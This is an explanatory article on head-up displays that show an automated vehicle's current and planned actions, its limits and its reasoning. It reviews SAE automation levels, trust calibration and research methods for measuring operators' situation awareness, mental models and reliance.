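# Head-up displays that show an autonomous vehicle's purpose, performance and process

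## What an operator needs to know about an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, with or without a person supervising. The person inside feels a lane change or a sudden slowing but often cannot tell why it happened or whether the vehicle is about to need help. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have proposed simple displays to provide this information. Many of the proposals use a head-up display (HUD), which projects information into the driver's forward view to keep their eyes near the road, and they commonly sort the information into three kinds. Purpose information covers what the vehicle is doing now and what it will do next. Performance information covers how well the automation is coping, including its limits, reliability and confidence. Process information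 covers what the automation detected, what it predicted and why it chose the action.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 45 km/h along a street of parked vans while a person in the driver's seat supervises. A pedestrian stands between two of the vans, visible only from the shoulders up, and the car slows to 25 km/h. The slowing feels the same to the supervisor whatever caused it, but the right response depends on the cause. The software may have detected the pedestrian and predicted that she could step out, in which case the supervisor should do nothing. It may have read a speed-limit sign. The cameras may have lost the lane markings, in which case the supervisor should get ready to steer. Or the software may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, in which case the supervisor should perhaps press the accelerator.

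### Supervisor, fallback driver, passenger

How much this information matters depends on the person's role in driving. The usual terms for these roles come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend partly on who performs the moment-to-moment driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. They also depend on who performs the fallback when something fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed the feature.

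| Level | What the system does while engaged | Role of the person in the car | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Do the rest of the driving and supervise | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Watch the road, supervise, intervene at once | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives, inside its design domain | Fallback-ready user | Take over on request or after an evident failure | Traffic jam chauffeur |
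| 4 | Drives and handles its own fallback, inside its design domain | Passenger | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Passenger | Nothing | None as of early 2026 |

A Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the events on a road, and the driver has to respond to the rest. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's plain-language chart for its driving automation standard, states that people using such a system are driving even when their feet are off the pedals. Under the standard, this role depends on the system's design, not the person's conduct, so someone who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. Display designers should probably design for that inattentive driver.

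Level 2 driving is also becoming harder to follow. The Hungarian motoring site Vezess reports in *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026) that a United Nations meeting in Geneva adopted rules in January 2026 that let Level 2 systems start some manoeuvres, such as a lane change or an overtake, without the driver's separate approval. The driver remains responsible for the outcome. A driver who used to order each lane change, and so knew about it, may now find out only when the car begins to move sideways.

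At Level 3, the person may stop watching. The system must request a takeover early enough for an appropriate response, but SAE International also expects the fallback-ready user to notice an evident fault that triggers no request, such as a broken suspension part. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023, and Waymo started the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020. Riders in such a taxi have no duties, including taking over, so a display may inform or reassure them but cannot improve takeovers.

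The term "operator" covers the supervisor and the fallback-ready user but not the passenger. One person can take all three roles on a single trip because the level of automation depends on which feature is running. With a Level 4 motorway feature, for example, the occupant is a passenger until the motorway ends and will generally then drive. The standard also includes a remote counterpart for each role. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026), an industry programme, has published guidance on training remote assistants for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, including advice on designing their interfaces. These assistants also have to work out what a vehicle is doing, but from a remote location.

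### Why a person who no longer steers loses track

Bainbridge (1983), writing mostly about process plants, pointed out the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. A plant may run automatically in normal operation and manually during start-up and abnormal conditions. Similarly, a Level 2 or Level 3 car handles easy driving and leaves the difficult parts to the person, often at short notice.

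An operator who has been monitoring an automated system may know rather little about the situation, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Attention declines during long monitoring, skills fade, and someone who only watches gets fewer chances to learn how the system behaves. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review behind much of the display work, gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

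In the laboratory studies they review, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but those who had other tasks and highly reliable automation detected failures poorly. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and with rare faults. In one flight simulation, doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes substantially improved the detection of later failures. Drivers usually have something else to do, if only on their phones, so the multitasking result seems more relevant to them.

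Lee and See offer two explanations for why operators check automation infrequently. The first is that operators who trust the system check it less, so they notice fewer faults and trust it more. The second, which they take from Neville Moray, is that infrequent checking is close to optimal because checking takes time and effort and failures are rare. If the second is right, telling operators to pay attention is unlikely to do much, and a display that makes each check quicker has a better chance of helping.

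Automation also deprives operators of cues. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who had judged his plant by the sound of the boiler and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerisation separated him from those cues. A driver with hands on the wheel feels the road surface through it. More importantly, a driver who has just braked knows why the car is slowing. Automation removes that knowledge, so the display has to restore some of it.

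### Situation awareness, mental models and trust

Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness is the standard description of what the operator has lost. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) summarises its three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the street of vans, the supervisor perceives a head above a bonnet and a drop in speed. She understands that the head belongs to someone who may cross, and that the car is slowing for that person. She projects that the car will creep past the gap or stop short of it. An operator needs to be aware of both the street and the car, and can be well aware of one while poorly aware of the other.

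A mental model is the operator's set of beliefs about how the automation behaves and where it fails, and it lasts longer than any one scene. For example, one supervisor may believe that the car brakes for any person in view, while another may have learned that it tends to miss people who are mostly hidden. When both see a person's head above the bonnet of another car, only the second supervisor moves a foot towards the brake.

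Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. A driver who trusts a system may leave it off because setting it up takes too long, while a tired driver may keep using a system she doubts. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own driving all affect whether trust leads to reliance, which is one reason to interpret answers on a trust questionnaire with some care.

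Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability and may lead to misuse, in which people rely on the automation where they should not, as when a driver uses a motorway feature on a street full of vans and reads messages there. Vezess reports that many people overestimate the Level 2 systems already on the road and treat them more or less as self-driving. Distrust falls short of the capability and may lead to disuse, as when a driver who has sat through a few needless slowdowns switches the system off for good, even on motorways where it works well.

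*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse and disuse more narrowly, in a way that suits single decisions. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. In the pedestrian example, disuse takes about a second: the supervisor has not seen her, thinks the car is moving needlessly slowly, and presses the accelerator.

Drivers need trust that is more than right on average. Lee and See add that it should have specificity. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the lane keeping but doubts the pedestrian detection if only the lane keeping is reliable. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when heavy rain starts and recovers when it stops. People seem to be slow to adjust their trust in this way. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, faults lowered trust over time, and it recovered gradually.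 A first-order differential equation could describe this pattern, in which a fault has its largest effect at once and a residual effect that fades exponentially. Their time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Trust that an operator builds from experience alone will therefore lag behind a capability that can change from one street to the next. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for showing the vehicle's capability directly.

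### The three bases of trust

The three kinds of information come from a theory of trust. In 1992, Lee and Moray proposed performance, process and purpose as the general bases of trust, and Lee and See developed the idea in 2004. In their account, performance is what the automation does, including its current and past operation, and covers its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how the automation operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers developed it and whether people are using it as intended.

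Lee and Moray tested the distinction with a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators rated their trust on three separate scales. Changes in how well the plant ran affected the performance ratings most, and whether the plant had a fault had the most influence on the process ratings. People therefore appear to make these judgements somewhat separately, although a pasteurisation plant gives its operator far more time to reflect than a car does.

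The bases of trust also support one another. People can infer something about a system's mechanism by watching it perform, and can guess at both its mechanism and its performance if they know what its designers intended. Trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Early on, purpose may be the only basis. In a study by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation began with high trust based on its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. A new owner who has read the vehicle's brochure is presumably in the same position.

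In other findings from the review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. This offers some reassurance to manufacturers who worry that showing drivers a system's weaknesses will put them off using it.

Lee and See's advice to designers begins with the instruction to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They then recommend that designers:

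- show the automation's past performance, and how that performance depends on the situation;
- reveal intermediate results of the process in a form that operators can follow;
- simplify the algorithms where possible;
- show the purpose, the design basis and the range of applications in terms of the user's own goals;
- train operators in the expected reliability, the mechanisms and the intended use;
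- check carefully any human-like features, such as a conversational voice, for the trust that they induce.

They rightly call this guidance tentative, since most of it follows from a conceptual model and from laboratory tasks in other fields. They also admit that the most capable algorithms can be the hardest to understand, and that a simpler, less capable system might therefore sometimes serve its operator better.

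The form of a display can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. More realistic imagery led people to rely more on automated target cues, and pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. This is a concern for windscreen displays, because attractive graphics over the road could have the same effect, whatever their content.

### How "purpose" changed its meaning

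In the theory, purpose is the reason designers built the system. A traffic-jam feature exists to relieve the driver in slow motorway traffic, and it still has that purpose while the car is changing lanes. In research on displays, however, purpose usually means the vehicle's current and planned actions.

The meaning of "purpose" has drifted. In 2015, Boyce and colleagues still defined it as what people created an intelligent agent to achieve. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues described the most basic level of transparency as "purpose and intention". In their desktop task, a program recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and at that level participants see how much weight the program gave to fuel, travel time and the risk of discovery on that mission. This is the current aim of a decision, not the reason for building the program.

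The newer meaning of purpose is more useful on a windscreen, since a driver hardly needs reminding every few seconds why the car has lane centring. But it excludes much of the old meaning. In Lee and See's theory, purpose includes the range of conditions a feature was designed for, whereas on a display that range is a limit and belongs with performance information. Process also narrows, from the general suitability of the algorithms to the reason for one manoeuvre. The 1992 theory therefore gives little support for showing an arrow for the next turn on the windscreen, and two studies that both report on "purpose information" may have shown people very different things.

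Under the newer meanings, the purpose information (what the car is doing) is that it is slowing to 25 km/h and will stop if it has to. The performance information (how well it is coping) is that it has only a partial view of the pedestrian and is not certain of her. The process information (how it reached the decision) is that it detected a person between two vans and predicted that she might step out. The purpose information would be the same if the car had misread a shadow, so it does not show by itself whether the slowing makes sense. The process information does, if it is true. The performance information also shows that the supervisor should watch the gap herself.

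### The transparency model

Many designers start from a different scheme, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Transparency here means the degree to which an interface lets the operator see the automation's state, reasoning and expected future. Boyce and colleagues describe the model as applying Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection to the machine, and as drawing on a framework that software engineers use to build agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, given what the surroundings allow and rule out. Level 3 covers its projected future state and the uncertainty about it. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels.

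Level 1 matches purpose information in the newer sense quite closely. It covers the car's speed of 25 km/h, its goal of getting past the vans and its plan to stay in its lane. Level 2 is process information. Level 3 has no single match, because it includes all three kinds of information. The statement that the car will stop if the pedestrian steps out is purpose information, because it describes what the car will do next. The prediction that she may step out is process information, because it is part of the reasoning behind the decision. The software's uncertainty about her is performance information.

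So the model has no separate level for performance. Uncertainty appears at the top level, and a failed sensor might count as part of the current state. Lee and See would also want the display to show how the car has handled half-hidden pedestrians in the past, but that record has no obvious place in the model. A designer who implements only Levels 1 and 2 may tell the operator almost nothing about how well the car is performing. The lack of a separate level also makes experiments harder to interpret. When Boyce and colleagues tested the model with a simulated ground robot, their fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so the comparison could not show which of the two made a difference.

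### Three places to put the information

A head-down display is a screen in the instrument panel or the centre console. It has room for detail, but the operator has to look away from the road to read it. An ordinary HUD puts symbols or short text at a fixed place in the forward view. An augmented-reality HUD aligns its graphics with objects in the road scene, for instance by drawing a frame around the car ahead.

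For the half-hidden pedestrian, a head-down screen could show a small plan of the street with a figure between two vans. An ordinary HUD could show a pedestrian symbol next to the target speed, which would explain why the vehicle is slowing, but the supervisor would still have to find the person. An augmented-reality HUD could put a frame around the pedestrian's head and shoulders. To do that, the system needs an accurate position for the pedestrian relative to the supervisor's eyes, because a frame half a metre to one side would mark a van instead. If the software doesn't detect the pedestrian, no frame appears, and the supervisor sees the same unmarked street she would see if nobody were there.

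## How to measure whether an operator understands

Before testing whether a frame around a half-hidden pedestrian helps the supervisor, a tester has to decide what counts as help. The supervisor might notice the pedestrian sooner. She might realise that the car is slowing for the pedestrian, or learn that the car tends not to detect people behind vans. She might leave alone an accelerator that she would otherwise have pressed, or she might only feel better informed. A display can produce any of these effects without the others, so a tester who chooses the outcome after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved.

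van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparent automation, two of them on cars, and kept the three outcomes in their title apart. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely the display was integrated with the main task.

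### Probe questions

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the scene and asks her factual questions. On a street lined with vans, for example, a perception question might be where the nearest pedestrian was, a comprehension question why the car had slowed, and a projection question what the car would do if the pedestrian stepped out. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used driving videos in an online survey, with one question of each type per scene.

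According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good probe question is clear, concerns something the operator needs to know, and has an answer that is plainly right or wrong. "Was anyone standing between the two white vans?" meets these criteria, but "Did you know what the car was doing?" does not. An operator who saw nothing would average 50 per cent by guessing on yes-or-no questions, and 25 per cent on questions with four options. Some testers give half marks for partly correct answers. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, a Level 3 simulator study, did this with two questions after each drive, which allowed only five possible scores per drive.

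In an invented example, 40 people supervise a simulated car with a display and another 40 supervise it without one. Each person answers ten multiple-choice questions. The display group averages 7.0 correct answers and the control group 6.0. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, is 2.0 in both groups. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.5. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the display group would outscore a random member of the control group about 64 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

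Guessing inflates both averages. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the control group knew about 47 per cent of the answers and the display group 60 per cent. Correcting for guessing gives a better idea of how much people knew, but d stays at 0.5 because the correction stretches the differences between scores by the same factor.

Freeze probes have better evidence behind them than any rival method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. In one of those reviews, SAGAT, a freeze-probe method, detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. The figure rose to 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with real freezes, an adequate sample and a separate analysis for each question or level. These percentages probably make the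 method look somewhat better than it is, because they assume that the expected differences existed and because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

Analysing each question separately matters because results can differ widely between questions about the same scene. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) tested vibration cues that alerted people in an autonomous car to road conditions. For two perception questions about an accident scene, the p-values for the effect of the cues were below 0.001 and 0.53. Averaging the two questions would have hidden this difference. But separate tests also increase the risk of false positives. The study had 11 perception questions, and 11 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 43 per cent chance of at least one false positive when no effect exists. *Buzz Buzz* therefore adjusted its tests for the number of comparisons.

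A tester also needs scenes of varying complexity. In 2025, *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* compared three displays using SAGAT. One display produced the highest comprehension and prediction scores in simple scenes, the displays did not differ significantly in moderately complex scenes, and two displays outperformed the third in the most complex scenes.

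SAGAT questions the operator while a simulation is frozen, so it cannot be used in traffic on a real road. The main alternative is to question the operator during the drive and record how quickly and accurately she answers. Moens and colleagues report that the leading real-time method detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. Its scores also varied with workload, perhaps because a busy operator has less time to look up the answer. It harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

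### Tests of the mental model

Probe questions are about a single moment in a drive. To test the operator's mental model of the vehicle, the tester describes situations and asks her to predict what the vehicle will do, or asks her to name the conditions in which it fails.

In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues measured understanding among 48 drivers in a simulator. Half the drivers had an icon that showed only whether the automation was ready or active. For the other half, the icon also turned yellow, flashed and beeped when the system met a limitation, such as worn lane markings or a motorcycle ahead. The researchers scored the drivers' answers to 11 questions: three on using the system, two on how the vehicle would behave and six on what the driver should do.

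Instruction before the drives raised accuracy from 43.5 to 60.7 per cent. The limitation messages made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.93) or to trust. They had limited scope to improve accuracy, because the yellow icon showed that something was wrong but not what, and part of the test covered how to switch the system on, which no such message could teach. However, the messages showed no benefit even on the six questions about what the driver should do. With only 48 drivers, the study can't rule out a modest effect.

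Multiple-choice predictions are easy to score, but drivers can guess, and they may repeat what they saw in the test drives. A better test would include situations they did not see in those drives. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review of trust and its assessment, argues that drivers need mental models that allow for new and unexpected situations. For example, a driver who has learned that the car misses half-hidden pedestrians should suspect that it will also miss a half-hidden cyclist.

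Open questions remove the guessing but are harder to score. Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) used them in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs* (human-machine interfaces). They showed 23 people film clips of a car switching between manual or assisted driving and automated driving, then asked them to describe what had happened and what it meant. Two raters scored the answers against a scheme agreed in advance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.03 for the descriptions and 0.53 for the meanings. The researchers did not analyse these scores further.

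### Self-rated understanding

It is far cheaper to have operators rate their own understanding. The usual tool is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) used after simulated automated drives. Participants rate the demands on their attention, the attention they could supply and their understanding. The usual formula is

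situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

A display that makes the drive feel two points less demanding therefore raises the score by two points, even if nobody understands anything better.

Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and probe scores. SART did correlate with rated workload, and people's ratings of their own awareness tend to follow their confidence. Outcomes also affect the ratings, since someone whose drive went well may conclude that she understood it. Supervisors also can't account in their ratings for things they never noticed, such as a pedestrian.

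TNO's questionnaire has a narrower aim. The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management wanted a way to judge whether a vehicle gives its user "clear and unambiguous" information. Souman and colleagues started with 24 statements and cut them to 15 with the help of seven experts. They then had 99 people use those 15 to rate six dashboard images, and kept nine statements. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the tester reverses the scores for negatively worded statements before averaging.

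The statements fall into two groups:

- Comprehension: the information is ambiguous, is confusing, is unclear or can have several meanings; I am uncertain what it means; I can comprehend it quickly.
- Perception: the information is legible, is easy to perceive and is presented clearly. Quick comprehension counts here as well.

In the film-clip experiment, each person saw every transition in either a deliberately clear or unclear version. The clear versions scored significantly higher on both groups of statements. But even the unclear versions scored on the positive side for comprehension, so no absolute score can show that a display is good enough. The researchers suggest comparing each new display with a benchmark display, but none exists yet. They tested only the Dutch wording.

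The same experiment shows why clarity ratings cannot be used to measure understanding. After each clip, participants said whether they would still need to steer, brake and pay attention. Their answers did not differ clearly between the clear and unclear displays. Participants seemed to assume that a driver must always be ready to do all three, which made them right when the car handed back control and often wrong when it took over. A legible display could also score well on all nine statements while showing false information.

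### Trust questionnaires

The most familiar trust questionnaire in this field, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has weaker foundations than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, note that the developers tested single words, while the finished scale consists of statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Later analyses tend to find two factors, trust and distrust. A driver can hold both attitudes at once, which a single total score conceals. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed older data using these two factors.

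A 2024 comparison in *Human Factors* found that two widely used trust scales are only weakly related, and that one of them separates performance, process and purpose as distinct factors. Two display experiments that both report higher trust may therefore have measured different attitudes. With the scale that separates the factors, a tester who adds an explanation of the car's reasons can check whether trust in the process changes while trust in the performance does not. However, "purpose" on such a scale may well have its older meaning of the designers' intentions, so a tester should read the items before using them to judge a display of the next manoeuvre.

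Whether a trust score is good or bad depends on how well the system performs. In the experiment by Manser and colleagues, trust in the Level 3 system fell between the first and second drives. The system drifted in its lane when the markings were poor and followed motorcycles too closely, so lower trust was reasonable.

### Reliance against reliability

Trust questionnaires also don't measure what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) write in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* that it is unclear how closely reported trust matches actual use, even in aviation. A tester can record reliance directly and compare it with how often the automation is right, which she knows from writing the scenarios.

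In another invented example, three drivers each experience 100 automatic slowdowns in clear weather, 95 of them justified, and 100 in heavy rain, 60 of them justified. A driver accepts a slowdown by leaving the pedals alone and rejects it by pressing the accelerator.

| Driver | Accepted in clear weather (95 justified) | Accepted in rain (60 justified) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 62 | Follows the system's reliability |
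| B | 95 | 93 | Relies too much in rain |
| C | 61 | 60 | Relies too little in clear weather |

Driver A looks calibrated, but her total doesn't show whether she accepted the right slowdowns. Suppose her 62 acceptances in the rain include 58 of the 60 justified slowdowns and 4 of the 40 mistaken ones. A fourth driver might also accept 62, but with 37 justified and 25 mistaken, which is about what she would get by accepting 62% of slowdowns at random. Tatasciore and colleagues call accepting a mistaken slowdown misuse and rejecting a justified one disuse. Driver A commits 4 acts of misuse and 2 of disuse, and the fourth driver commits 25 and 23. A display that helps people judge individual slowdowns should reduce both misuse and disuse.

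Driver B may also be acting reasonably. A needless slowdown wastes a few seconds, whereas accelerating towards a pedestrian could kill her. Someone who cannot tell the two cases apart should accept nearly every slowdown, whatever the system's reliability. So the comparison with reliability works best when the two kinds of error are about equally serious, or when the tester tells participants how serious each one is.

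### Takeovers, gaze and workload

Takeover time usually runs from the vehicle's request, or from the start of a failure, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover quality includes how hard she then brakes, how far she strays from the lane, and how close she comes to a collision. These measures are closer to safety than any questionnaire and can show that a display works, but they reveal little about why it works or what the driver understands. A driver can brake in time because a loud tone startled her. On the street of vans, if the car has correctly slowed for the pedestrian, the supervisor who understands best doesn't take over. Moens and colleagues call it an error to assume that awareness directly causes performance, since other factors intervene.

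Eye tracking shows where people look, second by second, without interrupting them. One summary measure is gaze entropy, which *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* calculated over six areas, including the mirrors, the road and the dashboard. If p is the share of time that a driver spends looking at each area, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

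Gaze entropy is 0 for a driver who stares at one area and about 2.58 bits for one who divides her time equally among six. A high value could mean careful scanning or aimless wandering. Only four of the ten studies that Moens and colleagues gathered found a significant correlation between an eye-tracking measure and SAGAT or a variant of it. Gaze also reflects only perception, so a supervisor may look straight at a pedestrian without realising that the car has not detected that person. With augmented-reality displays, it is also hard to determine from eye-tracking data whether the supervisor is looking at the frame around a pedestrian or at the pedestrian inside it.

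Workload is worth measuring alongside understanding because higher workload can reduce understanding. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. A display that takes effort to read could therefore reduce the awareness it was meant to improve. However, van de Merwe and colleagues found promising gains without added workload where people supervised agents or responded to the agents' proposals.

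### Finding out which information does the work

Many tests compare a full display with no display. If operators do better with the full display, the tester still does not know whether purpose, performance or process information made the difference. To find out, she can use a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design, in which each kind of information is either present or absent, and randomly assign operators to the eight conditions.

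| Purpose | Performance | Process | Mean probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5.0 |
| Yes | No | No | 5.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 5.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5.0 |
| No | No | Yes | 6.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6.0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.0 |

The main effect of process information is the average of the four conditions that include it minus the average of the four that do not, or 6.5 − 5.0 = 1.5. The main effect of performance information is 0.5, and that of purpose information is zero. Performance and process information also interact, since performance information adds one point when people can see the reasons for a manoeuvre and nothing when they can't.

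Comparing the first and last rows gives a gain of 2.0 but doesn't show where it came from. The gain combines three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. In this example, the tester would probably credit the purpose symbol with part of the gain, although it contributed nothing. In another case, a useful explanation could offset the harm from a distracting gauge.

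With 20 people in each condition, the design uses all 160 participants to estimate every main effect, comparing 80 people with 80. Interactions are harder to detect. The extra point from combining performance and process information is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of a main effect, so the tester needs four times as many people to estimate it as precisely.

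Supervisors can also infer one kind of information from another. "Person detected between vans" is process information, but most supervisors would infer from it that the car is about to slow. Conditions with more kinds of information also tend to have more on the screen, so the tester should keep size, brightness and position as similar as she can. If eight conditions are too many, she can compare the full display with three versions that each lack one kind. This shows what each kind adds to the other two, but not what it would do alone.

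### Questions the control group cannot answer

Even a well-designed experiment can give a misleading result if its questions ask about facts that only the display showed. In the first invented example, the display group scored 7.0 and the control group 6.0. Suppose two of the ten questions asked how confident the car was about the pedestrian and which sensor had detected her, and only the display showed this. Both groups average 5.5 on the other eight questions, but on these two the display group averages 1.5 and the control group 0.5. The entire one-point difference then comes from questions that the control group could only guess at.

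Such a result shows that people noticed the display and remembered what was on it, but not that they understood the street any better. This problem arose in an Army experiment on transparency. It is easy to miss because a tester who writes questions about the three kinds of information will naturally draw them from the display.

Dropping every question that can be answered only from the display would be unfair to the display, which exists partly to reveal facts that nobody can see through the windscreen. The tester can instead report these questions separately from those that both groups could answer by watching the road and feeling the car move. The most informative questions are probably those whose answers follow from the display but don't appear on it, such as whether the car would still have slowed if the vans had hidden the pedestrian completely. The tester can also give the control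 group the same facts on an ordinary dashboard screen, so that the experiment tests the value of putting them on the windscreen.

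## Showing what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next

Purpose information can be as simple as a green icon or as detailed as a line drawn over the road. Designers show it in four main forms, each of which helps prevent a different misunderstanding.

| What the display shows | Misunderstanding it should prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | The driver thinks a function is on when it is off, or the reverse | Lane centring has dropped out and nobody is steering |
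| Current manoeuvre | The driver mistakes a deliberate movement for a fault, or a fault for a deliberate movement | The car moves left, and the driver can't tell a lane change from a drift |
| Next manoeuvre | The driver is surprised by an action, or waits for one that never comes | The driver expects the car to take the exit, and it carries straight on |
| Planned path | The driver knows the action but not where the car will go | The car will pass a cyclist, but the driver doesn't know how closely |

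### Which functions are on

A driver who doesn't know that lane centring has switched off may let the car drift out of its lane. Researchers call this misunderstanding mode confusion. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites road studies of Level 2 cars in which drivers believed the automation was on when it was off, or failed to engage it properly.

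Carmakers mostly show the mode with coloured icons in the instrument panel. In Kia's *Display and control*, part of an owner's manual, green means the motorway assistant is operating, grey means standby, and blinking white means the driver is pressing the accelerator. Nissan's 2025 Leaf also uses green for active, but its white speed-control icon means standby, so a driver who changes brands has to learn a new meaning for white.

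Some states have no icon. In a Polestar, a car in the symbol means the system is keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. If no car appears, the system only holds the stored speed, so a driver who sees a queue of traffic ahead needs to notice that the car is missing from the symbol.

In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) tested how well people read a production display. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, with the instrument panel in view. Half saw a simple layout and the other half saw a complex one. Half of all participants received a short introduction to the icons beforehand. After each video they answered questions about what the system had been doing.

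The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body that ran the study, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that almost everyone could tell when the adaptive cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most people struggled when a vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's range, and neither the training nor the layout helped. Most untrained people also failed to notice when lane centring was temporarily inactive. Training helped people recognise this state and understand the reason for it, but many trained people still could not explain it. The layout affected which parts of the display people relied on but did not make the lane-centring information more usable.

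In both of the difficult states, something is missing from the display, either the picture of the vehicle ahead or the lane lines. The driver may have to brake or steer in these states, so a designer should probably mark them with something that appears, such as a flashing outline where the lane line used to be. The videos may have made the task harder than real driving, because viewers could not feel the steering go slack. But the viewers also had nothing else to do and expected questions, which would have made it easier.

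Redrawing the picture of a driver-assistance function may do little to clarify who is in control. Kim and colleagues showed 1,080 people with experience of Level 2 driving one of 45 instrument displays. These combined three pictures of adaptive cruise control, five of lane keeping and three ways of handling the instruction to keep hands on the wheel. The pictures of the two functions had no detectable effect on who people thought was controlling the speed or the steering. Over 30 per cent thought that the car had full control of speed and distance, while over 8 per cent thought that the driver did. All 45 displays included the same two standard icons, so the study tested changes to the main pictures but not whether mode icons are useful.

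Written instructions had a clearer effect. Without a reminder, 82.5 per cent of respondents knew they had to keep their hands on the wheel. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8 per cent, and the icon with a written instruction raised it to about 94 per cent. The survey's introduction had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel, so about one in six people who saw no reminder were wrong or unsure about a rule they had just read.

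Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, changed the names of the modes as well. They showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute displays for seven automation systems. One group saw names such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", with short reminders of the user's duties. The other saw names modelled on current marketing, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders. The first group identified the user's role correctly 73 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, a large effect (d = 1.32). The groups did not differ significantly in judging which activities, such as napping or watching a film, each system allowed.

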